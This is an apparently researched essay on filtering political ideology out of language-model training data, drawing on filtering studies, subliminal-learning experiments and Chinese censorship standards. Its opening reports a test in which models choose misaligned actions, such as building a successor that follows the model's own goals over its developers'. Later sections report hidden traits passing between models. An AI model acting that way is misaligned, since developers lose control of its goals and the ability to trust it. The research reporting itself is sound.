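For comparison, they trained another model on the unfiltered corpus plus invented documents about AI systems that face a dangerous choice and act well. These made up about 1% of the training text. A third model got invented documents about AI systems that act badly. The test asked each model to choose between two actions, such as designing a successor that follows its developers' goals or one that follows the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action:

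| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training | After, told "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 41% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Both of these changes | 4% | 16% | 11% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 27% | 27% |

Before post-training, removing the writing about AI lowered the rate by 14 percentage points, and adding good examples lowered it by 36. After post-training, removal lowered it by only 4 points, or 10 when the prompt identified the model as an AI assistant. The good examples still lowered it by 22 and 29 points, respectively. Among models trained on the good examples, removal made no consistent difference after post-training.

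Even the 14-point difference may overstate the effect of removal. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, which would have raised its score towards 50%. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

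The good examples also had an advantage, because the researchers wrote them to match the test, with about 2,800 documents for each question. But on 1,503 other questions with no matching documents, the base models' rates were 40% for the unfiltered model, 22% for the filtered one and 6% for the one with good examples. Examples that dealt directly with dangerous choices helped much more than classic stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion.

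Filtering reduced general ability less than the good examples did. The average score on seven ordinary tests was 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered model and 45% for the model trained with good examples.

Filtering may have a weak effect partly because deleting text does not supply a better alternative. The filtered model's training data contained few examples of an AI facing a hard decision, and its answers to personality questions moved towards random guessing. Similarly, a model trained without socialist writing would not become neutral on wages by default, because it would still learn from all the other writing about wages.

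For facts, adding text worked worse than removing it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite biology documents to include errors, then mixed them into the last phase of training. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because even false biology helped them guess.

### Removing passages instead of whole documents

Deleting a whole document because of a few sentences wastes the rest of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge, such as biology. A classifier labels each token in context, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stay in the model's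 input, but training doesn't teach the model to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

Replacing medical tokens with placeholders left the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, able to predict medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Deleting whole documents was much less effective, with a result equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods worked better as the models got larger. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Removing tokens slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

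A model can learn a surprising amount from short passages. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. A filter that removes whole documents would have to delete many harmless ones to catch such phrases.

One objection to filtering is that a model can't be careful about a subject it doesn't recognise. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

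Rathi and Radford think the first model succeeded by distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was much worse at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease, as one would expect if both were unfamiliar. If they are right, the result probably won't carry over to politics. Words like "wages", "owners" and "fair" occur in every kind of writing, so they would all still be familiar to a model trained without the socialist passages.

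Filtering also becomes much less effective when the classifier makes even slightly more errors, as Rathi and Radford found by deliberately flipping some of its labels. A developer can compensate by removing more text, including much that is harmless. This lowers performance on other subjects, though larger models partly make up for it by learning more from the remaining text.

### Unwanted text that helps

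Insults and threats resemble political argument more than medicine does, because they too consist mostly of ordinary words. Filtering them has had mixed results.

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile. Some versions left out documents that a classifier had scored as toxic, meaning profane, insulting or threatening. The models trained on the most strictly filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxic text, a skill that moderation tools need.

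They also answered ordinary questions less well. The strictest filter removed 39% of C4 and lowered average scores by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues point out that having less text could explain some of this drop, but their other results suggest it doesn't explain all of it. Removing 27% of C4 for low quality raised scores by 1.2%, while removing 24% for toxicity lowered them by 2.0%. A toxicity filter can remove good writing because the books in the Pile have some of its best prose but also the most swearing and sex.

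Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained small Olmo models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a trait while it writes. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100:

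| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic at first but less toxic after each of these corrections. Weak steering made both models only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with few examples of a trait represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated things, so a correction disturbs those too. More examples would give the trait a clearer representation that is easier to target. The benefit generally peaked at around 10% 4chan text and shrank beyond that.

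The model with bad examples in *Alignment Pretraining* followed a similar pattern. It made bad choices most often before post-training, but afterward it made them less often than both the unfiltered model and the filtered one. When the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate of bad choices after post-training was 45% or 46%, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. Unwanted text may therefore help only if it comes early or is spread throughout training.

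The 4chan posts came from the site's "politically incorrect" board, which is known for far-right politics. Li and colleagues therefore trained models with and without a large amount of extreme political writing, but they tested the models for toxicity, not political views.

### Why politics is a different target

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these results are mixed because filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a small part of its corpus, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or adherence to a set of principles. Rathi and Radford guess that their success with filtering would extend to a model's character, but they didn't test this. The results on AI behaviour fit O'Brien and colleagues' view better, since removing the text had some effect but much less than adding good examples.

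A political outlook includes knowledge of ideas, such as the labour theory of value, and tendencies, such as siding with strikers. Filtering might remove the knowledge more easily than the tendencies, leaving a model that still takes sides but explains its positions badly.

Dangerous biology also has a technical vocabulary, so two words from a list could identify most of the relevant documents. Political content is harder to recognise. F1, a common measure of a classifier, combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Rathi and Radford's classifier for medical documents scored 0.94. Ceron and colleagues' precision and recall figures for Qwen on news articles give an F1 of 0.64 for the left and 0.77 for the right. The comparison favours the medical classifier, because a language model labelled its test documents, while human experts labelled the news articles. Even so,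 a filter that misses half of the left-leaning articles would leave most of the left-leaning outlook in place.

Technical knowledge is also concentrated in fewer places. Longpre and colleagues removed one source at a time from the Pile. Removing PubMed, a database of medical research, lowered the model's scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%. Removing academic papers raised its scores on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing the web pages from Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9%. The team attributes this to general web pages and books already covering academic subjects. Web pages and books also cover politics, and most of the partisan documents in Olmo 2's corpus came from sources other than prominent news outlets.

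Some evidence also suggests that political lean is spread out inside a trained model. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) describes an attempt to cancel a single partisan direction in a model's internal activity. The model then wrote neutrally about Bernie Sanders and the minimum wage, but it still used left-leaning framing when asked about repealing Obamacare or adding judges to the Supreme Court. The experiment changed a finished model, not its training data, and used only a few prompts.

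Finally, biology questions have right answers, so a team can test whether its filter worked. Before removing socialist writing, a developer would have to decide whether the model should lose its knowledge of socialism, its ability to express socialist views, or only its tendency to express them by default. Losing the knowledge would make the model worse at history, and changing the default might not require removing any text.

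### The missing political experiment

No published experiment appears to have removed political or economic writing from a corpus, trained a model on the rest and tested its views. The political experiments mostly add text, as Feng and colleagues did with partisan news and Reddit posts. Graham and colleagues also trained models on questions and answers copied from think tanks, 147 from right-leaning ones such as the Heritage Foundation and 92 from left-leaning ones. They found that training on this human-written text can make a model lean the same way on other topics, as training on their machine-written answers had. Neither result shows what a model would lose if such text were left out of its training data.

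Experiments that remove text have measured things other than political views. Longpre and colleagues, for example, trained models without books, social media or legal documents and tested them on question answering and toxicity. Cutting off training data at a certain date removes far more than political writing.

Training the models for such an experiment would be affordable. *Alignment Pretraining* estimates that each of its models cost about $35,000 to train, and the unfiltered one is public. A team could therefore train one model with political documents removed and another with an equal amount of unrelated text removed for about $70,000, or two of each for $140,000. Finding the political documents would be harder, because Ceron and colleagues' classifier is slow and misses many of them.

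## Why an ideology is hard to cut out of a corpus

No experiment has tested this directly, so the argument that an ideology can't be cleanly removed rests on four points and on evidence from related experiments. An ideology has no clear edge, so any filter deletes too much or too little. Classifiers miss more text from one side than from the other. A model can pick up a view from text that never states it. The text left after any deletion still has its own political balance.

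### Where socialism stops

A developer removing socialism from a corpus would delete the *Communist Manifesto* and keep a bread recipe, but much of the writing that carries socialist ideas lies somewhere between them. A history of the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union has to explain what the members wanted and why they thought they deserved it. In *Commonwealth v. Hunt* (1842), the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that a union was not in itself a criminal conspiracy, and students of labour law still read the court's reasoning. John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* makes a case against banks and landowners through the story of one family. *Karl Marx and the Close of His System* (1896), by the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, quotes Marx at length in order to refute him.

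Böhm-Bawerk's main criticism of Marx is that the third volume of *Capital* contradicts the first on how a product's price relates to the labour that goes into it. A model trained on this criticism but on neither volume would learn that Marx contradicted himself, but little about what the contradiction was.

Filtering a corpus by subject would remove criticism of Marx along with Marx's own writing. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, developed a method for finding the subject a set of documents is biased towards. They note that the method detects whether the subject is present, and that it may barely distinguish text arguing against something from text arguing for it.

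Filtering by stance has a different problem, which is that informational and political texts are hard to tell apart. Ceron and colleagues give the example of a text that describes a country's tax system. It may seem purely informational, but shifting its focus slightly towards the system's inefficiencies makes it political. They doubt that even experts could draw this line consistently. For the latest version of their study, two people labelled the stances of 200 training documents. Their agreement scores were 0.89 on environmental protection, 0.70 on free-market policy and 0.48 on budget cuts and debt reduction.

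Filtering can work even when a category has no sharp boundary. O'Brien and colleagues successfully filtered out dangerous biology, although it shades gradually into harmless biology. They could accept losing some harmless papers because knowing slightly less microbiology doesn't make a model politically biased. In politics, the choice of what to delete determines whose accounts of a group or idea the model learns from. If the developer deletes only texts that advocate socialism, the model learns about it from historians and opponents. Deleting everything that discusses socialism would also remove much of labour history and a good deal of economics and case law.

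Rathi and Radford's method, which leaves passages in the input without training the model to predict them, partly solves this problem. Applied to Böhm-Bawerk's book, it would let the model use Marx's words to make sense of the criticism without being trained to produce them. But the model would still have to explain Marx mainly in his critics' terms.

### Errors that fall unevenly

The classifier that Ceron and colleagues used to count partisan documents could also serve as a filter. On news articles, it found 59% of those that leaned left and 75% of those that leaned right. Take an invented corpus of a million documents, of which 60,000 lean left and 25,000 lean right, and assume that the filter also wrongly flags 2% of the neutral ones:

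| Documents | Before | Deleted | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 60,000 | 35,400 | 24,600 |
| Right-leaning | 25,000 | 18,750 | 6,250 |
| Neutral | 915,000 | 18,300 | 896,700 |

The filter deletes 64% of the partisan documents, but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents rises from 2.4 to 3.9. A developer who used it to remove politics even-handedly would end up with a more lopsided corpus, and a quarter of the deleted documents would be neutral.

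The change in the ratio depends only on how the two miss rates compare:

New ratio = old ratio × (1 − left recall) / (1 − right recall)

A more accurate classifier therefore doesn't necessarily help. On 145 partisan documents from a training corpus, the same classifier found 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones. At those rates, 14,150 partisan documents would remain in the invented corpus, fewer than half as many as before, but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be 4.1. With so few test documents, the gap between 81% and 89% could be due to chance. The gap on news is far too large to be due to chance, since that test used 1,148 left-leaning and 627 right-leaning articles.

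The table is a simplification, because the classifier gave some partisan articles the opposite partisan label instead of "neutral", and a filter that deletes both sides would delete those too. The published precision and recall imply about 100 such articles among roughly 630 errors. However they divide between left and right, the ratio would still be about 3 or higher.

The 2% is also a guess. On news, the classifier wrongly flagged 14% of the neutral articles. At that rate, the invented corpus would lose 128,100 neutral documents, more than twice the number of partisan ones deleted. The rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because the classifier labelled so few of them as partisan.

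It is uncertain whether the higher ratio would change the model's answers. The model's default answer to a question about rent control depends more on the mix of people who write about the subject than on how much of the corpus is political. If filtering removes three quarters of the documents by right-leaning landlords and three fifths of those by left-leaning tenants, the default could shift towards the tenants' views. But the documents that get past a classifier are probably the least openly partisan, and they may have less influence than would be expected from their number.

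The developer could restore the ratio to 2.4 by putting back 4,000 of the deleted right-leaning documents. Or the filter could delete only left-leaning documents, leaving 24,600 of them and all 25,000 right-leaning ones, a nearly even split. Both changes are easy, but the developer first has to decide what the ratio should be.

### Rebuilding what the filter removed

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover a fact that a developer had removed from its training data if hints remained in other documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements giving the distance or direction between known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden place, and the team added noise to the distances, so no single statement was enough to identify a place. When asked which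 city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time. It also did better than chance at picking out the local food.

In another task, the team trained models on documents that each recorded a single coin flip. The coin landed heads 70% of the time for some models and 80% for others. By asking each model about its coin, the team could tell which of the two most models had been trained on. Distinguishing the coins with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many documents.

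This is weaker evidence about ideology than it first appears, because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris from pretraining and only had to attach a new label to it. A developer who removes socialism from the pretraining data also removes the concept that the hints would point to. Models trained without dangerous biology or medicine scored close to chance on those subjects, so they evidently did not rebuild that knowledge from the remaining data. Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability to infer facts from scattered hints as unreliable, and thought that 2024 models were unlikely to show it in more complicated, realistic cases. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so their estimate may be out of date.

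In one respect, a doctrine is easier to reconstruct than a hidden city, because many of its parts appear in other texts. Adam Smith and David Ricardo connected the value of goods to labour before Marx did, and the British factory inspectors' reports that Marx relied on describe the working day in detail. A model trained on these texts might never produce Marx's theory, but it would have much of the material for it.

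A model can pick up a political attitude from far fewer hints than it needs to pick up a theory. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 answers about musical taste that mentioned no party, politician or policy. One version of the answers expressed a preference for country music, and the other for pop, indie and hip-hop. Training on the country version moved the model to the right on unrelated subjects, while training on the other version moved it to the left. On 85 prompts that probe for hard-right views, scored from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.09 and the country-music model scored 0.65.

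Ordinary office writing had a similar effect. Fifty answers to questions about hiring, performance reviews and workplace conflict moved the model left about 90% as far as 200 left-leaning answers about economics had. The office answers tended to explain individual problems as structural ones. Training on economics also changed which physical direction the model chose, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. The original model picked the "right-hand" option 47% of the time, compared with 54% or 55% for the models trained on right-leaning economics and between 39% and 42% for those trained on left-leaning economics. Graham and colleagues suspect that this result about directions reflects a shallow association between words.

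They cite as a precedent Betley and colleagues' 2025 experiment, in which archaic bird names brought out nineteenth-century answers.

A filter for political writing would not remove the songs, the office advice or the text about birds. But GPT-4.1 could connect country music with conservatism only because it had learned from its corpus that the two go together, and deleting enough political text would weaken that connection too. Like other text added at the end of training, these examples would also probably have a much smaller effect if they were mixed into a full corpus.

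### Traits passed through unrelated data

Deleting human political writing might also fail to remove an ideology if the corpus contains text written by another model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the experiment that first suggested this, by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a copy without those instructions was trained on them. The copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Researchers call this effect subliminal learning.

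Gisler and colleagues tested this with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase statements about other things, such as software updates. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or contained words related to the animal. A student model trained on a dolphin-lover's paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. When the sentences attacked dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies, the student still chose dolphins 18 points more often. The figures for eagles were 11 and 13 points. The effect was small for two of the other three animals and not statistically significant for the third.

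If a political lean passed between models this way, no filter that checks documents one at a time would catch it. But the effect depends on several conditions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it could vanish when the prompt changed. One student model named a wolf in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13% when it was empty.

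Nief and colleagues also concluded that the effect comes from LoRA, the add-on method used for Qwen's consistency training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. With 25,800 training examples, a student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all its parameters, and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA add-on. But the effect also grew stronger with more data and with penalties that hold a model close to its starting point. Training all the parameters took orders of magnitude more examples to produce the effect than training a small add-on did. Because pretraining corpora are very large, the 3% result is less reassuring than it seems.

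The teacher and student usually have to be closely related as well. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this in small base models. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any model in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random parameters and been trained on the same corpus in a different order, 19% of students did, with a median increase of less than one percentage point. A few gained far more, so the effect does occur between different models, but it is usually tiny.

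The student also does not always acquire the teacher's exact preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured changes in 30 preferences, and in 75% of its comparisons some other preference grew more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could strengthen a student's preference for green more than for emerald. If political views transferred in the same way, a teacher's view on rent control might give the student a view on housing or landlords instead, and a test for the original view would miss it.

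This matters to developers because companies such as OpenAI now train on text that their earlier models wrote. A company that deleted human political writing but kept text from an older, unfiltered model might bring back some of that model's lean. However, the strong results come from students that are copies of their teachers, and a model trained from scratch on a filtered corpus would not be a copy of another model. The experiments also measured preferences for animals and colours, which don't have to be defended in an argument as political views do. Jürß and Liò offer some further reassurance that hidden bias can be detected. They studied data that carried a bias even after its makers had removed every explicit mention of the subject. The subject was often still identifiable from the data set as a whole, although less often when the model that wrote it was unknown.

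### Choosing what remains

Even a perfect filter would leave the developer to decide how much political writing to keep. Each of these rules, applied to the invented corpus, has some claim to be neutral:

| Rule | Left-leaning kept | Right-leaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the balance of the web | 60,000 | 25,000 |
| Keep equal numbers | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Match an electorate that votes 45% left, 55% right | 20,455 | 25,000 |
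| Keep neither | 0 | 0 |

A corpus that keeps the web's balance of political views reflects who writes online. Using equal numbers of texts from each side seems fair when there are two sides, but becomes arbitrary once anarchists, Christian democrats and monarchists are included. Matching the views of an electorate gives a balance that changes at the next election and differs between countries. Removing both sides still leaves centrist editorials, and Ceron and colleagues accept that centrism is itself an ideology.

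They go further and call real political neutrality impossible, because it would require treating defenses of Nazism the same as any other opinion. They ask developers to document what is in a corpus instead of trying to balance it.

Writers who aim for balance may not achieve it. Graham and colleagues' "balanced" economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The answers may have leaned right, or the model may have started on the left and moved towards the centre. We can't tell which without already knowing where the centre is.

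A filter can still be useful without producing a neutral model, because even an imperfect cut can change a model's default answers. In the worked example, deleting half of the union organisers' documents reduced their weight. Removing writing about AI also improved a base model's choices, although much of that improvement disappeared after post-training.

Developers also can't avoid choosing by leaving the corpus alone. Filtering and deduplication that were not aimed at politics had already removed 96% of the web documents collected for Olmo 3. Ceron and colleagues found that differently curated corpora lean in the same political direction, but to different degrees. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which they consider the least curated of the pretraining corpora they studied, differ significantly from Olmo 3's corpus on foreign policy and free-market economics. Different sources and dates may explain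 some of that difference, but curation plausibly contributes to it.

So the impossibility of neutrality is a strong objection to a company that advertises a filtered model as free of ideology, but a much weaker one to a company that states which balance it wants, publishes how it filtered the data, and measures whether the model moved toward that balance.

### What existing filters remove by accident

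Filters that developers already use give some idea of the mistakes a political filter would make. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, applied four existing filters to English sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. Two are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, and two are classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The researchers also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and answers while an assistant is in use.

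Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of deleting it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

The team deliberately chose many hard cases, sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% can't be applied to everything such filters delete. The students also agreed with each other only moderately, and they were lenient. One reason they gave for keeping sentences was the visibility of sex workers, and their examples included an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad that many developers would be happy to remove. The audit is better evidence that filters ignore context than of how often they are wrong.

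It also shows whose text the filters affect. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list of sexual terms flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. The figures were 61% for women and 47% for men. Google's researchers used this list to build C4, and it ignores context. Stranisci and colleagues cite an earlier study of C4 by Dodge and colleagues (2021), which found that lists of this kind suppress non-pornographic writing by gay and transgender people and by sex educators.

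Quality filters that favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas may well also have the unintended effect of removing accounts of low-paid work, since people in poorer places write many of them.

A word list for socialism would also catch unrelated text. "Union" occurs in articles about credit unions and the European Union, "strike" in baseball reports, and "class" in school timetables and computer code. Requiring several terms to appear together would spare most of these texts, but would still catch labour histories that use all of them.

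The guardrails had the most trouble with political writing. All three guardrails, but none of the four filters, flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners for a voter drive. The students gave the loss of a political viewpoint as a reason for keeping a sentence in 54 cases, and they objected to a politically slanted framing in 17. Qwen3Guard, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, has a category for politically sensitive topics, which made up 23% of its objections to sentences that no filter had flagged. If a developer cleaned a corpus with such a guardrail, the guardrail maker's idea of what is sensitive would help determine which politics the next model learned.

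### What a model loses

Removing ideological content harms, among others, people who use assistants to learn about politics. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), cited by Ceron and colleagues, estimate that about 13% of eligible voters in the United Kingdom may have used conversational AI to inform their choice. They found that using it improved political knowledge about as much as searching the web did.

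A filter that deleted every discussion of communism would damage the coverage of history first, because it would also delete most accounts of the Russian Revolution, the Cold War and modern China. Yakura and colleagues met the same difficulty with the Second World War. A filter that deleted only texts by communist authors would remove fewer facts, because historians would still supply the dates and events. But it would remove the pamphlets, speeches and letters in which participants explained themselves, so a model would describe what they did better than why they did it.

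The same narrow filter would make it harder for a model to explain a view to people who reject it. A common objection to the labour theory of value is that a slow worker's product would be worth more than a fast worker's, because it took longer to make. Marx answers in the first chapter of *Capital* that value depends on the time production normally requires, given the usual skill and equipment. Plenty of textbooks repeat this answer, so a model trained without Marx might still learn it. But the objection is shorter and catchier than the reply, and critics have less reason to include the reply. A conservative who wanted to understand or argue with a socialist colleague would get a weaker version of the colleague's case from the model.

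No one has tested whether a model would also get worse at recognising propaganda, but related results suggest that it might. Strict toxicity filtering made Longpre and colleagues' models worse at identifying toxic text, and partisan training made Feng, Park and colleagues' models more likely to miss misinformation from their own side. A model trained without any Chinese state media might not associate "the Four Confidences" with the Communist Party, and might repeat the phrase in a summary as if it were ordinary description.

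A model can recover some of the loss by looking things up. Like O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, a model trained without Marx could probably work from a text in its prompt, such as a chapter of *Capital* that a student pasted in. This helps only when someone knows which text to supply. A user who asks whether a leaflet is propaganda usually doesn't know where its phrases come from, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't suggest where to look.

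The developer's reason for filtering therefore matters. If the developer objects to an assistant volunteering socialist opinions, removing socialist writing might reduce the habit, but it would also reduce the assistant's ability to explain those opinions to someone who asks. Consistency training changed Qwen's default answers without removing any documents, though a long enough argument or further training may bring the old answers back. Removing the documents protects better against that, but the model loses knowledge that both supporters and opponents of socialism use.

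## Governments and companies that have tried to set a model's politics

Most developers don't announce what political balance they want, but the Chinese government, Elon Musk and the Trump administration have each stated political aims for language models. China regulates both the training data and the finished model's answers. Musk promised to rewrite the training data for Grok, his company's model, but the best-known changes to Grok were to its instructions. The US government sets conditions for the models it buys but doesn't tell developers what to train on.

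### China's rules for training data

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", twelve official values that include patriotism and harmony. The measures prohibit content inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the nation's image. The article on training data is less political and calls for lawful sources and more accurate, objective and diverse data. Any service that could shape public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register. By November 2025, 611 services had done so, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

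China's detailed political requirements for training data are in a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect in November 2025. Alibaba's cloud division, Baidu and DeepSeek helped to draft it. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open data set, a developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. After collection, the developer must sample the data again, apply the same limit, and then filter everything that remains using keywords, classifiers or manual checks.

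"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content. Many are ordinary legal risks, such as defamation and copyright infringement, but the list also includes inciting subversion, undermining national unity and harming the national image. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft of a companion standard on training data. CSET's summary, *Cybersecurity Technology*, explains that "safety" in that standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

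Because the 5% rule applies to whole sources, a small difference in the share of prohibited articles can decide whether a developer keeps a site. If 6% of the 100,000 articles in a foreign newspaper's archive counted as harming China's image, the developer would have to give up the archive, including 94,000 acceptable articles. At 4%, the developer could collect the archive and remove only the 4,000 prohibited articles. The standard doesn't specify how large the sample must be, so chance also affects the result. If a developer checked 100 articles from a source where 8% were prohibited, the source would have about an 18% chance of passing.

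Further tests apply to the filtered data and to the finished model:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Filtered data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
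| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

These limits allow a good deal of prohibited text. A corpus that was 4% prohibited material could pass the manual check, and also the automatic one if the software detected only half of that material. For comparison, left- and right-leaning documents together made up only about 5.4% of the pretraining text that Ceron and colleagues sampled.

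The standard is formally a recommendation, but one of its stated purposes is to support registration, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it. In a note to the translated standard, CSET says it is unclear whether the stricter parts can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, cite press reports that Chinese companies filter problematic information out of training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. They also describe a "mainstream values corpus" built by the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, so the state supplies approved text as well as restricting other text. The state also influences models it doesn't regulate, through the state media text that Waight and colleagues found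 in open corpora.

### What Chinese models refuse and what they still know

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8%.

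Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models in that test. A refusal suggests that someone trained the model to avoid a subject or blocked its answer, but an invented biography is harder to interpret, since the model may also have made it up because its training data contained little about the person.

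Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with requests a citizen might make, such as for help with a lawful petition. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused the requests in English:

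| Setting of the request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain the 62-point gap for the Chinese models, because the requests differed only in their setting. But the American models also refused more often when the setting was China, perhaps because organising there is riskier for the person asking. Part of the gap may therefore have causes other than Chinese rules.

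The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise other people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, despite being required to uphold socialist values. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, which targets collective action more than criticism.

In Chinese, the same models refused less openly. About 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English, avoided the request without refusing it, for instance by sending the user to official channels. A test that counts only refusals would miss these answers.

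A model's agreement with official positions also depends on the language used. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones, but that wouldn't by itself explain a difference between languages within one model.

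None of these tests shows directly whether the behaviour comes from the corpus or from later training. Pan and Xu argue that training data can't be the whole explanation. If censored Chinese text were the cause, each model should censor much more in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. These results are good evidence that the Chinese web alone isn't responsible, but weaker evidence against deliberate filtering, because a developer who follows the standard filters English text too, and a political filter would mostly affect sensitive subjects.

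Other evidence points more clearly to post-training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models sometimes answer censored questions correctly, so filtering can't have removed all the knowledge. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a Qwen base model with its post-trained version. Researchers adjusted the base model until its internal activity matched the post-trained version's on harmless prompts, but the two still differed sharply on China-sensitive prompts. A pair of Llama models did not. Post-training therefore seems to have changed how Qwen handles these subjects, though the comparison can't show that anyone intended the change.

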